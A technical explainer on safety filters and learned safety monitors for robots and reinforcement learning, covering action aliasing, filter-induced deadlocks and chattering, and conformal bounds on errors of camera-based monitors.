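A filter can also make it harder for the algorithm to converge because of action aliasing, the effect from the previous section in which the filter replaces different rejected proposals with the same action, so they earn the same reward. If the best action for the cart at 2.5 m and 3 m/s is to brake at 1 m/s², a learner that proposes full acceleration gets no sign that it should propose less acceleration.

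Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate the future reward $q(s,a)$ of each action, and then adjust the policy in the direction that increases $q$. An accurate critic is flat over the range of rejected proposals, so there is no slope to follow there. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* shows that when an action has several components, the slope vanishes only in directions perpendicular to the edge of the set of safe actions.

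The same paper compares this arrangement with one in which the filter is the last layer of the policy. The critic then judges only safe actions, and the training program works out how a change in the proposal would change the filter's output. For the humanoid's filter with a single barrier, where $n$ is the direction in which the barrier function rises fastest, that relationship is

$$\frac{\partial v_{\text{safe}}}{\partial v_p} = I - \frac{n\,n^{\mathsf T}}{\|n\|^2}$$

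With the obstacle straight ahead, this matrix passes on any change in sideways speed but multiplies any change in forward speed by zero, so the information about forward speed is lost every time the filter intervenes. A critic, by contrast, is never perfectly accurate, and its errors can leave a slight slope that helps the policy.

The paper proves that both arrangements have the same best achievable score. They also learn identically under some algorithms that choose actions at random and estimate only the value of each state. They learn differently under TD3, an algorithm whose policy always gives the same action in the same state. The table gives TD3's average scores on four simulated tasks, without a remedy for aliasing and with each of three remedies. Higher (less negative) scores are better.

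| Task | Filter in environment | With reward penalty | Filter in policy | With distance loss | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Steadying a quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Steering past obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Heating a building cheaply | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

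The reward penalty subtracts points in proportion to the squared size of each override. It takes little compute, but the results are sensitive to its weight. On the obstacle task, where the best safe route runs close to the obstacles, the largest weight lowered the score from −34.2 to −48.1.

The distance loss bypasses the reward and pulls the policy's proposal directly towards the filter's output. This moves the proposal only as far as the edge of the safe set. The penalty critic estimates all the future overrides a proposal will lead to, so it can also move the policy away from the edge. Both methods require differentiating through the filter, and training took between 3.5 and 12.5 times as long as with the filter in the environment.

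Each remedy's score is the best of four weights, which inflates it somewhat, and the scores varied widely between runs. Still, with the filter in the environment, as in the theorem, performance was better without a remedy in three of the four tasks.

### Replacing, projecting and masking

The choice of replacement action doesn't affect the best achievable score, but it affects learning. Krasowski and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on learning with hard safety guarantees and found three approaches. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a fallback or a random safe action. Projection swaps it for the nearest safe action. Masking restricts the policy to safe actions in advance, like a preemptive shield, so no proposals are rejected and this kind of aliasing can't occur.

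Masking is simple when there are only a few actions. For continuous actions, the researchers rescaled the policy's output to fit the safe range. If the full range is −2 to 2 and the safe range is −1 to 1, an output of 2 becomes 1 and an output of 1 becomes 0.5. Their method requires both ranges to have the same centre. The cart at 2.5 m and 3 m/s has no such safe range, because it can't even coast safely.

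They compared the three approaches on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, using five learning algorithms with ten seeds each. All three prevented every violation, while the unfiltered algorithms still had some after training converged. On the quadrotor, replacing an unsafe action with a random safe one earned the most reward on average and needed the fewest overrides.

Projection makes only small corrections, but it moves every rejected proposal to the edge of the safe actions, so the learner explores the edge far more than the interior. Actions on the edge also tend to leave fewer safe actions at the next step. Small rounding errors sometimes left the projection problem without a solution, so the robot needed a fallback anyway.

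The tests also gave mixed support to the advice from Könighofer and colleagues to credit the reward to the action the robot carried out. This helped with projection but hurt with replacement, possibly because a random safe action is often one the policy would rarely choose. Crediting the proposed action and subtracting a penalty for each override worked best with both methods. However, the robot earns the most reward near the middle of its safe set in these tasks, so the penalty and the reward favour the same behaviour, whereas they can conflict in tasks like steering past obstacles.

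### FAITH: a learned filter that also handles unsafe starts

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues applied the theorem's recipe to a humanoid with 29 joints. Their method, FAITH, uses a neural network as the filter, so the robot needs neither a model of its dynamics nor a solver at runtime. For a proposed action $a$, the network outputs a corrected action $a'$ and learns to make this loss small:

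$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\|a' - a\|^2 + \lambda \max\big(0,\ H(s,a') + \delta\big)\Big]$$

Here $H$ is another network's estimate of the worst future harm, which is positive if a violation is coming, and $\delta$ is a small margin. The first term keeps corrections small, and the second penalizes actions that $H$ classifies as unsafe.

The same formula applies when every action is unsafe. The second term is then positive for every action, so a large weight $\lambda$ favours the one with the least predicted harm. If the filter minimizes the loss exactly, the predicted harm of the action it selects exceeds the minimum by at most $D^2/\lambda$, where $D$ is the largest distance between two actions. With $D = 2$ and $\lambda = 100$, this bound is 0.04.

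The task policy trains through the filter on task reward alone. Because the filter is also learning, the policy's environment changes between policy updates, though it stays fixed during each one. The harm estimates also contain errors. Zhang and colleagues therefore don't claim a formal guarantee. In their tests, the results depended heavily on the settings. On the cart-like machine, FAITH scored −220.6, close to the best possible −219.4, and was safe in every episode that began in a safe state. With a quarter of the usual maximum $\lambda$, it was unsafe in nearly all of those episodes.

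On the Circle task in Safety-Gymnasium, training through the filter also improved both score and safety. FAITH scored 19.2 with no violations, but when the filter was added only after training, the score fell to 9.0 and 1.6% of episodes were unsafe. A new policy trained through the finished filter scored 18.5 with no violations, which suggests that a filter can be built once and reused.

The humanoid, a simulated Unitree G1, had to follow walking commands without letting any part of its body enter protected zones, which represented people. It stayed out in 99.95% of 4,096 runs and kept 97% of the reward of an unfiltered policy, which stayed out in only 80.4%. With a simpler barrier filter on its walking speed, the robot stayed out in 99.71% of runs and earned almost the same reward, even though its policy hadn't trained with that filter.

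In a harder version, a push at the start of each run could knock the robot over. FAITH kept it out of the zones in 85.5% of runs, compared with 84.5% for the best barrier filter, a difference that could be due to chance. Its reward was much lower, at 80 against 115.5, because it often gave up its balance and fell away from the zone. Only entering a zone counts as harm, so falling away from one counts as safe. The researchers demonstrated both recovering and falling away on a physical G1 but report no success rates.

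### Training against an opponent

An opponent that is also learning breaks the condition of unchanging dynamics, because the same action can have different results as training continues. *Turning Safety into Competence* (September 2026) extends the theorem to two-player games. If both players have perfect filters, any Nash equilibrium of the filtered game, meaning a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, is also an equilibrium among safe strategies in the original game. This is because a player that could gain by switching to another safe strategy could make the same gain in the filtered game, where the filter would let its actions through. The result doesn't cover an opponent that may break the safety rules.

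The researchers tested the idea on a game between two simulated four-legged robots on a field 5.2 m long and 3 m wide. Each robot tries to reach the other's end first, and it loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They first trained the filter against an adversary that tried to make the robot fail, then trained the playing policies with the filter on.

These policies won 76.5% of their games against a pool of other methods and avoided violations in 90.0%, so the filter was far from perfect. The strongest opponent in the pool won 11 percentage points more games than it lost against them, compared with 54 to 75 points more against the other methods. Some opponents in the pool had no filter, so the filtered policies were hard to beat even for players the theorem does not cover.

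Adding the same filter to the other policies after training raised their safety rates by up to 22.4 percentage points but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points. In a second version, with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter cut the win rate of the strongest of the other policies from 68.1% to 46.0% and didn't improve its safety rate. That policy had trained with episodes that ended at each violation.

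The researchers also played the attack-and-defence version on a physical robot against a person, with ten trials in each role. The robot trained with the filter scored in seven attacks and held out until time expired in seven defences. It avoided violations in eight attacks and nine defences. The strongest rival succeeded in five attacks and six defences, so the filter's advantage on hardware is based on very few trials. A robot trained with CPO committed no violations as a defender, but it never stopped the attacker, because it crossed the field without challenging the person.

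## A robot stuck behind an obstacle: when filter and planner cancel out

The proof in the previous section covers policies that learn with the filter switched on. Many robots instead combine a filter with a planner that steers straight at the goal and ignores obstacles. The filter prevents collisions, but it can cancel the planner's command and leave the robot stopped short of its goal, which control engineers call a deadlock.

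### Why the robot stops, and whether it escapes

In this example, a robot can set its velocity directly. Its planner commands a speed of $k$ times the distance to the goal, with $k = 0.5$ per second, so from 4 m away it commands 2 m/s. An obstacle stands between the robot and the goal, and a barrier filter like the one in the G1's training limits how fast the robot may approach the obstacle. At the surface, the permitted approach speed is zero, so the filter removes any part of the commanded velocity that points into the obstacle and keeps the part along its surface.

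At a point on the side of the obstacle away from the goal, the straight line to the goal enters the obstacle at a right angle. If the robot is at this point, a distance $D$ from the goal, the planner commands a speed of $kD$ directly into the obstacle. The filter removes all of it, so the robot stops even though both components are working as designed.

A real robot never sits exactly on that point, so its fate depends on what happens after a small sideways displacement $s$. The goal is now slightly to one side, and the planner's command includes a sideways speed of $ks$ back towards the centre line. But the surface curves away from the robot. If its radius of curvature is $R$, it has tilted by an angle of about $s/R$, and a part $kDs/R$ of the forward command now points along the surface, away from the centre line. Together these give

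$$\dot s \approx k\,s\left(\frac{D}{R} - 1\right)$$

If $D$ is greater than $R$, the displacement grows and the robot slides off. If $D$ is smaller, the robot slides back and stays. The table uses $D = 4$ m throughout.

| Obstacle | $R$ | $D/R - 1$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round pillar, radius 1 m | 1 m | +3 | Slides off |
| Elliptical bench, half-length 4 m, half-thickness 1 m | 16 m | −0.75 | Trapped |
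| Flat wall | Infinite | −1 | Trapped |
| Hollow, curving round the robot | −2 m | −3 | Trapped |

At the pillar, a displacement of 1 mm grows to 10 cm in about three seconds. A goal behind a round pillar is always more than $2R$ away, so with this planner the robot never stays stuck behind one for long. At the bench, any small displacement halves every 1.8 seconds. The bench also has two unstable resting points near its ends, 3.92 m either side of the middle, and a robot that touches the long side anywhere between them slides to the middle. The goal's position matters as well as the obstacle's shape, because the robot would slide off the same bench if the goal were more than 16 m away.

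### Stable traps, endless circles and runaways

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, proved that such traps can occur even with a single convex obstacle. They studied a controller that combines planner and filter in one optimization problem. It must satisfy the barrier condition and, as far as that allows, reduce a goal function $V$ that is zero only at the goal. The robot can come to rest on the obstacle's edge where $V$ and the barrier function $h$ change fastest along the same line, so that $\nabla V = c\,\nabla h$ for some positive $c$. The resting point is stable if

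$$H_V - c\,H_h > 0$$

in the directions along the surface, where $H_V$ and $H_h$ are the matrices of second derivatives, which measure curvature. For the planner above, $V = k\|x\|^2/2$ with the goal at the origin, and if $h$ is the distance to the obstacle, then $c = kD$ and the condition becomes $k - kD/R > 0$. This is the same rule, $D < R$.

The round obstacle in their own example does trap the robot, because their planner corrects sideways errors six times as strongly as forward ones. If that ratio is $q$, the term in brackets becomes $D/R - q$. With their values of $R = 1.5$ and $D = 4.5$, it equals $3 - 6 = -3$. In *Safety of Dynamical Systems with Multiple Non-Convex Unsafe Sets*, Notomista and Saveriano (2021) simulated the same ratio with the pillar's dimensions, $R = 1$ and $D = 4$, and the robot got stuck there too.

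*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines more generally how a filter can affect a planner that would reach its goal unaided. The unwanted resting points all lie on the edge of the safe region, and their positions don't depend on the barrier function or its rate constant, so engineers can't remove them by retuning the barrier condition. For a single bounded obstacle in the plane, if each unwanted resting point is either stable or a saddle (stable in one direction and unstable in another), there is always one more saddle than stable point, so the total is odd and at least one always remains. The bench has two saddles and one stable point, and the pillar has one saddle.

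Some filtered robots keep moving but never reach the goal. In a three-dimensional example by Mestres and colleagues, the unfiltered motion spirals in to the goal, but a spherical obstacle of radius 1 blocks the way. The filtered motion includes a limit cycle, a closed loop that the robot repeats forever. This loop lies on the sphere's surface and takes 6.3 seconds to complete. In two dimensions, a large enough rate constant rules out limit cycles, but it also lets the robot approach obstacles faster.

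A safety filter can also drive a robot ever farther from its goal. Suppose a cart with position $x$ and speed $v$ must obey the rule $v \ge x - 1$, in metres and seconds. A cart standing still at the goal, $x = 0$, obeys the rule. But a cart that starts at 2 m must move away from the goal at 1 m/s or more. The minimum speed rises as the cart moves, so after five seconds it is at least 149 m away. Mestres and colleagues prove that every linear system with fewer independent controls than state variables has some straight-edged limit with this effect, whatever the controller. If the obstacle is bounded, a large enough rate constant prevents the effect. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) gives conditions under which a linear system with a single straight-edged limit gets stuck, moves away without bound or always reaches its goal.

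### Chattering

A filter that works in discrete time steps can also cause chattering, which makes the robot shake. The planner drives the robot towards a limit, and the filter passes each command until one is unsafe. The filter then pushes the robot back, which makes the planner's next command safe again, and the cycle repeats.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, trace it to what the filter minimizes. Their filter already plans a safe path several steps ahead, but the usual version minimizes only the next correction. It therefore tends to wait until the robot is very close to the limit and then correct hard. Their version minimizes a weighted sum over the next $M$ steps:

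$$\sum_{j=0}^{M-1} w_j\,\big\|\pi(x_j) - u_j\big\|^2$$

Here $\pi(x_j)$ is the planner's predicted command at step $j$, $u_j$ is the command the filter would send to the motors, and $w_j = 0.85^j$ in the tests. A small correction now can prevent a large one later, so the filter starts correcting earlier and more gently.

The test used a small drone whose planner commanded it to swing 1.5 m to either side, although the permitted area extended only 0.75 m. The drone made five flights with each filter.

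| Filter | Variation in the command | Largest correction | Steps corrected, out of 497 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.59 | – | – |
| Next step only | 30.26 | 0.46 m | 76 |
| Next step, with a penalty on rapid changes | 15.86 | 0.44 m | 299 |
| Ten steps | 6.18 | 0.30 m | 194 |

With ten steps, or 0.4 seconds, the drone's swing near the limit fell from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm. Chattering is uncomfortable and can also lead to a violation. The filter's guarantee assumes a known bound on the errors in its model, and engineers may not have measured those errors for such rapid commands.

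With the longer prediction, the filter changes the planner's command more than twice as often, and in simulation each calculation took about 60% longer. The filter also has to query the planner about states the robot hasn't reached yet, which is possible with a neural network but not with a human pilot. The penalty on rapid changes doesn't require such queries, but it also alters quick movements that are safe.

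Longer prediction would bring the robot to rest more smoothly, but it would still be stuck behind the bench. A prediction of 0.4 s is far too short to get the robot around the bench's 4 m half-length, and the filter still keeps its commands close to those of the planner, which steers into the bench.

### Changing the filter or nudging the robot

One remedy is to add a rule that makes the robot go round. In *Using Circulation to Mitigate Spurious Equilibria in Control Barrier Function*, Gonçalves, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023) require a minimum speed along the surface, which rises as the gap $d$ to the obstacle shrinks:

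$$T \cdot u \ge \beta(d)$$

where $u$ is the robot's velocity and $T$ is a unit vector along the surface. With $\beta(d) = 0.5 - d$, for instance, a robot touching the bench must slide along it at 0.5 m/s or more, and beyond half a metre the rule no longer forces it to circle.

The designer must choose the direction of $T$ in advance, so the robot may take the longer way around the obstacle. The goal must also lie outside the zone where circling is compulsory. In three dimensions, no continuous choice of $T$ works for every direction the surface can face, because any continuous tangent vector field on a sphere is zero somewhere (the hairy ball theorem). Gonçalves and colleagues describe a workaround for spaces with an odd number of dimensions. Even in the plane, the robot can stop where $\beta(d) = 0$ if the planner's command points exactly opposite to the circling direction.

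Other changes to the filter leave different gaps. The combined controller that Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada studied can also stop in open space. Tan and Dimarogonas (2021), in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, eliminate all of those stopping points but only one type on the boundary. Notomista and Saveriano map the obstacles to balls in an imaginary space, where the balls move and shrink to avoid the robot. The robot can then deadlock only if positions coincide exactly, and they demonstrated the method on a real robot. But Xue and Figueroa (2025), in *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions*, point out that the method only works in static surroundings and that no formula for the mapping exists for many complicated shapes. Their own filter guides the robot along the surface of obstacles of any shape, including hollow ones, and they prove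 that it reaches the goal under their assumptions. They treat the robot as a point with a safety margin around it, which excludes tight passages, and they don't cover stops caused by motors too weak to satisfy every constraint.

Nudging the robot is simpler. Sensor noise alone would probably be enough to free it at the pillar, but at the bench the nudge has to move it 3.92 m sideways from the middle, or it will slide back.

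Nudges work better when robots block each other. In *The Before, During, and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022), two robots with safety filters meet head-on and stop just before colliding, each short of its goal. Breaking the symmetry can be enough to prevent this kind of deadlock. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) detects it from the angle between the robots' relative position and relative velocity, then changes one robot's speed by the smallest amount that lets one go first. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) uses a similar speed change. Changing speed alone can't help a single robot whose planner steers it into a bench.

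### Changing the planner or the route

Engineers can also adapt the planner to the filter, either by training a learned policy with the filter present or by tuning a few parameters of a simpler planner. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) simulate batches of 512 filtered runs, measure how far the robot stays from its goal, and adjust the planner and the filter together to reduce that distance. Each adjustment leaves the planner able to reach the goal when no obstacle interferes.

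In a simulated area with five elliptical obstacles, the original settings produced three stable traps. After tuning, all remaining resting points were unstable, and every sampled run reached the goal. With one round obstacle, a single unstable resting point remained, as the theory requires. So far, the method covers only linear systems with linear planners. Mestres and colleagues also give an example with a non-convex obstacle where a stable trap exists for every planner that would otherwise reach the goal, so tuning can't always succeed.

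Tuning the planner to get the robot around the bench would make it correct sideways errors much more slowly elsewhere. $D/R$ is a quarter for the bench, so the robot escapes only if the planner corrects sideways errors at less than a quarter of its forward rate, or below 0.125 per second. In open space, removing 90% of a sideways error would then take more than 18 seconds, compared with 4.6 seconds before.

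Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada instead rotate the goal function as the robot nears the obstacle, so the planner's command never points straight into it. The planner must pull more strongly in some directions than others, because rotating a pull that is equal in all directions changes nothing. Their proof covers one convex obstacle, and Tan and Dimarogonas note that it assumes the enlarged optimization problem always has a solution. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar, 2025) extends the conditions for traps to corners where several obstacles overlap, but does not settle which remedy to use.

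The most general remedy is to search a map for a route round the obstacle and give the robot intermediate goals along it. The robot behind the bench starts 4 m from its goal, but every route round the bench takes it at least 5.06 m from the goal at some point. Unlike a planner that must bring the robot closer to its goal at every moment, a search can find such a route. However, the robot needs a map of the whole obstacle and enough time to search it. Xue and Figueroa judge graph searches too slow to update in real time when obstacles move unpredictably. Optimizing the whole path takes much more computation as obstacles become more numerous and complicated. Replacing the obstacles with spheres speeds up the calculation but can block routes that really exist.

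### When a stopped robot is a hazard

The robot resting against the bench never violates its barrier condition, so it meets its safety specification, which mentions only collisions. But if the bench stands beside a fire exit, the robot may be blocking people's way out. A drone stuck in the same way hovers until its battery runs out, then falls. In *When are safety filters safe?*, Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025) point out that a filter can enforce its stated rule while parts of the robot's state that the rule doesn't cover grow without limit, as the cart's position did, even if they would have stayed bounded without the filter. They recommend checking those quantities when designing the filter.

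The missing requirement is liveness, which Xue and Figueroa define as eventually making progress towards the goal and reaching it. Like "eventually reach the charger" in the section on shields, liveness isn't a safety rule, so a monitor can never detect a violation of it. If the robot has a deadline, such as reaching its goal within 60 seconds, a monitor can detect a violation when the time runs out.

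Earlier warnings are harder to design. A monitor that checks only for zero speed would miss the robot circling the sphere. One that raises an alarm whenever the distance to the goal increases would interrupt the robot on its way round the bench. Whichever test it uses, the monitor needs a fallback other than stopping, such as searching for a new route or calling an operator.

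## Monitors learned from camera images, and how their errors are bounded

Most of the monitors described so far check something that engineers can define with a formula, such as a distance or a joint angle. Engineers have no such formula for spilling a bag of sweets, because the robot can't measure where each sweet is and nobody has good equations for how a soft bag moves. But a person can tell from a photograph whether the sweets have spilled, so engineers can train a monitor on labelled images. It is then difficult to find out how often the monitor is wrong.

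### Keeping sweets in a bag

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built such a monitor for a Franka robot arm that picks up an open bag of Skittles. They recorded 1,300 runs with two cameras. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, grasped the bag without spilling any Skittles in 150, and spilled some in the other 150.

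From these recordings the researchers trained a world model, a learned simulator with two parts. An encoder turns each image into a latent state, a list of numbers that describes what is in each part of the picture. A second network predicts how those numbers will change after an action. The researchers then labelled the images by hand and trained a classifier to output the safety margin, a score that is positive if the sweets are in the bag and negative if any have spilled. They learned the safety value by trial and error inside the world model, without spilling any more real sweets, using the same discounted equation as ShieldVLA. This training also produced a fallback policy, which chooses the action with the highest safety value.

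A separate simulated task shows why the safety value is needed as well as the classifier. A robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one failed run, the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen. The safety value was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

On the real arm, the filter predicts 15 times a second which latent state the proposed action would lead to. If that state's safety value is 0.3 or less, the fallback takes over. To get a policy that reliably made spills for the test, the researchers trained one on demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed so that nothing fell out. With an open bag, this policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs. The filter reduced that to 4 of 15, and three of those four runs each lost a single Skittle. The filter did not interfere with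 a well-trained policy, which lost one Skittle in 15 runs with or without it.

The same filter prevented spills when the Skittles bag was a different colour or sat on a black tablecloth, but it failed on two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder recognized the new bags as similar, but that the world model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves. They say the method has no formal assurance, because the world model, the classifier and the safety value can all contain errors.

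### Scoring a grasp before it fails

A robot can also fail by losing sight of an object or gripping it badly. Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, score each proposed action from 0 to 1 on three criteria:

- Visibility: whether the object is in the camera's view and near the centre.
- Recognizability: how closely the image resembles those in the policy's training demonstrations.
- Graspability: how well the gripper lines up with a good grip on the object.

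The importance of each criterion changes during the task. The gripper should keep the object in view on the way, for instance, but inevitably blocks the view as it closes. A small network therefore sets the weights $w_i$ for each state $s$, and the safety margin is

$$h(s,a) = \sum_i w_i(s)\, s_i(s,a) - \tau$$

where $s_i$ are the three scores and $\tau$ is a learned threshold. With equal weights, the monitor recognized only 1.9% of safe states as safe, compared with 98.4% with learned weights.

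A second network, $Q$, estimates the lowest margin that lies ahead if the policy $\pi$ carries on:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = \min\big\{h(s_t,a_t),\ \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, \pi(s_{t+1}))\big\}$$

Unlike the safety value, $Q$ is negative when this policy is likely to fail, even if another policy could succeed. When $Q$ is negative, the filter changes the action in small steps, each in the direction that raises $Q$ fastest, and stops when $Q$ is no longer negative or after ten steps.

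Ahmed and Begum collected the training data for $Q$ in a digital copy of the scene, which a computer built from 100 photographs in about 20 minutes. They ran the policy there about 500 times per task, moving objects by up to 5 cm, turning them by up to 30 degrees and adding noise. About 40% of the runs failed, which added examples of failure to the training data without risk to the real robot.

On a physical Franka arm with similar disturbances, the policy alone succeeded in 25% of attempts to pick up a sweet and 20% of attempts to put an object in a bowl. With the filter, it succeeded in all 50 trials of each task. The figures without the filter are less certain, since 25% of 50 trials isn't a whole number, but the improvement is far too large to be due to chance. By the $3/n$ rule, the true failure rate with the filter could still be as high as about 6% per task. The copy's predictions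 about contact were also slightly optimistic, since it predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality. Beyond 5 cm or 30 degrees, the monitor's predictions became unreliable.

A monitor can detect danger without being able to steer the robot out of it. Ahmed and Begum also trained an ordinary learned barrier function, which separated safe from unsafe states almost perfectly. But its value was nearly constant across the unsafe region, so it gave the filter almost no direction to follow, and only 6.9% of corrections worked. TAIL-Safe avoids this by training $Q$ to peak at the demonstrated actions and slope away on all sides.

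### Checking every input of a small network

The strongest check is a proof that covers every possible input. Take a tiny monitor for the cart from the first section, with a single artificial neuron:

$$N(d,v) = d - 0.5v - \max(0,\ v-2)$$

The monitor classifies a state as safe when $N \ge 0$, and the state is actually safe when $d \ge v^2/4$. Because the neuron is off below 2 m/s and on above it, the network is a linear formula in each range, and a program has only two cases to check. Up to 2 m/s, $N \ge 0$ means $d \ge v/2$, which is at least $v^2/4$. From 2 to 4 m/s, it means $d \ge 1.5v - 2$. This bound exceeds $v^2/4$ by $(v-2)(4-v)/4$, which is never negative in that range. So the monitor never accepts an unsafe state at speeds up to 4 m/s. The proof doesn't extend to 5 m/s, where the monitor accepts a distance of 5.5 m although the cart needs 6.25 m to stop.

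Each extra neuron can double the number of cases, so 20 neurons can produce about a million. Verification programs rule out many cases at once, but the work still grows quickly with network size. The proof also assumes that the braking formula and the sensor readings are correct. *Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So and colleagues, 2025) notes that learned barrier functions need this kind of certification before they can guarantee safety. The paper's own filter avoids this certification by simulating a fallback.

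It is difficult even to state what to prove about a camera-based monitor, because someone would have to define every image a camera could produce just before a spill. Neither the Skittles filter nor TAIL-Safe has such a proof. However, Nakamura and colleagues compared their image-based monitor almost exhaustively with the true safe set for a simulated car. They could compute this set on a grid because the car had only three state variables. The monitor wrongly classified 0.3% of states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe.

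### Bounding errors with recorded failures

When proof is out of reach, engineers can measure errors on recorded runs that played no part in training. Conformal calibration uses such runs to choose the monitor's threshold. Suppose there are $n$ recorded unsafe actions, and the monitor gives each a danger score. To miss at most a share $\delta$ of unsafe actions, the engineers calculate

$$k = \lfloor \delta (n+1) \rfloor$$

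and refuse every action that scores at least as high as the $k$-th lowest score on the list. A new unsafe action is equally likely to fall at any of the $n+1$ positions among the recorded ones, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most $k/(n+1)$, which is no more than $\delta$. With 598 recorded actions and a target of 2%, $k$ is 11 and the bound is 1.84%. A target of 0.1% would require at least 999 recorded failures.

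The bound holds even for a poor monitor, but a poor monitor has to block many safe actions to meet it. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show this in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* with a robot arm that tilts an opaque bottle, which may be empty or full of rice. They calibrated two monitors on 50 spills, with a target error rate of 12%. One monitor used only a camera, and the other also used a touch sensor on the gripper. With a full bottle, both let the robot spill rice in 14% of 50 trials, close to the target. Pouring from an empty bottle is harmless, but the camera-only monitor allowed it in only 18% of trials, compared with 60% for the monitor with the touch sensor.

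The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new unsafe action comes from the same mix of situations as the recorded ones. It's also an average over all kinds of hazard, so the monitor may miss one kind much more often than the others.

### A threshold that adapts while the robot runs

A robot's surroundings can change after calibration. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents ACoFi, a method that adjusts the threshold during operation. ACoFi uses the same kind of learned safety value as the Skittles filter.

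Before each action, the network predicts a safety value $Q_t$. After the action, the next image allows it to calculate an updated value $R_t$ for the same action. The overestimate is

$$S_t = \max(0,\ Q_t - R_t)$$

The filter records these overestimates and uses them to set an allowance $q_t$. If we ignore small discount terms, the filter lets the policy act only if $Q_t - q_t$ is at least a chosen limit, such as 0.1. If the predicted value is 0.6 and the allowance is 0.3, the action passes. If worse recent predictions have raised the allowance to 0.7, the fallback takes over.

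The allowance is the level that a share $1-\alpha_t$ of past overestimates stayed below, and $\alpha_t$ changes at every step:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the latest overestimate exceeded the allowance and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the target error rate and $\lambda$ is a learning rate. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, an error lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which raises the allowance, and a step without an error raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one step in five has an error.

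The proof adds up these changes. Over $T$ steps, the average error rate is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t = \alpha + \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\lambda T}$$

If $\alpha_t$ falls to about zero, the allowance becomes infinite and the fallback takes over. No further errors can then occur, so $\alpha_t$ never drops below $-\lambda$. With $\alpha_1 = 0.2$, the average is therefore at most $0.2 + 5/T$, which is 25% after 100 steps and 20.5% after 1,000. The argument doesn't require exchangeability, so it holds even if the surroundings change completely.

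However, the guarantee covers only the learned safety value. An error means that the network's prediction was too high according to its own later estimate, not that the robot hit something. The guarantee allows errors on a fifth of steps, and these could all occur near obstacles. It also doesn't establish that the fallback works. Huriot and colleagues call it a soft guarantee for these reasons.

ACoFi was tested on a camera-guided car in Safety-Gymnasium, in 25 runs of 1,000 steps each. The table gives averages per run. A step counts as unsafe if the learned safety value is too low.

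| Filter | Unsafe steps | Steps under the fallback | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| ACoFi, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| ACoFi, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

With $\alpha = 0.2$, adapting the threshold cut unsafe steps by about three-quarters without reducing the number of goals reached. But with any filter, fixed or adaptive, the car reached only about one-fifth as many goals as it did without one. The results also depend heavily on the learned value, which is used both to control the filter and to count unsafe steps.

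Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, criticize this reliance on the network's own estimates. If the world model is wrong, successive estimates of the safety value can agree and still be wrong. In their example, a simulated car entered a slippery zone where it traveled 1.5 times as fast as in its training data. It hit an obstacle with ACoFi and with two other learned filters.

Their filter compares the latent state that the world model predicted with the one the encoder derives from the next image. The larger the recent differences, the wider the range of possible states it checks, and it uses the lowest safety value in that range. In the slippery zone, the differences grew and the filter steered the car away in time. Their theorem bounds how often the prediction error exceeds that range, provided the run resembles the calibration runs. It doesn't cover errors in the safety value,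 or a hazard that the encoder leaves out of the latent state.

### When the policy and the monitor miss the same hazard

Suppose a policy proposes an unsafe action 1% of the time, and its monitor missed 2% of unsafe actions in calibration. If the policy's unsafe actions resemble those used in calibration, one action in 5,000 will be unsafe and go undetected. If the policy errs mainly because it misses objects that the monitor also misses, the rate could be as high as one in 100.

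*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* measured this effect in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball to a goal past a block. One filter used the planner's own latent state. Another received the same images as the planner but had its own encoder, trained only to tell safe actions from unsafe ones. Both were tested on 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one and unsafe in the other. The filter that shared the planner's latent state told none of the pairs apart, because the planner's encoder hadn't preserved the block, even though it was visible in the images. The filter with its own encoder got 86% of the pairs right.

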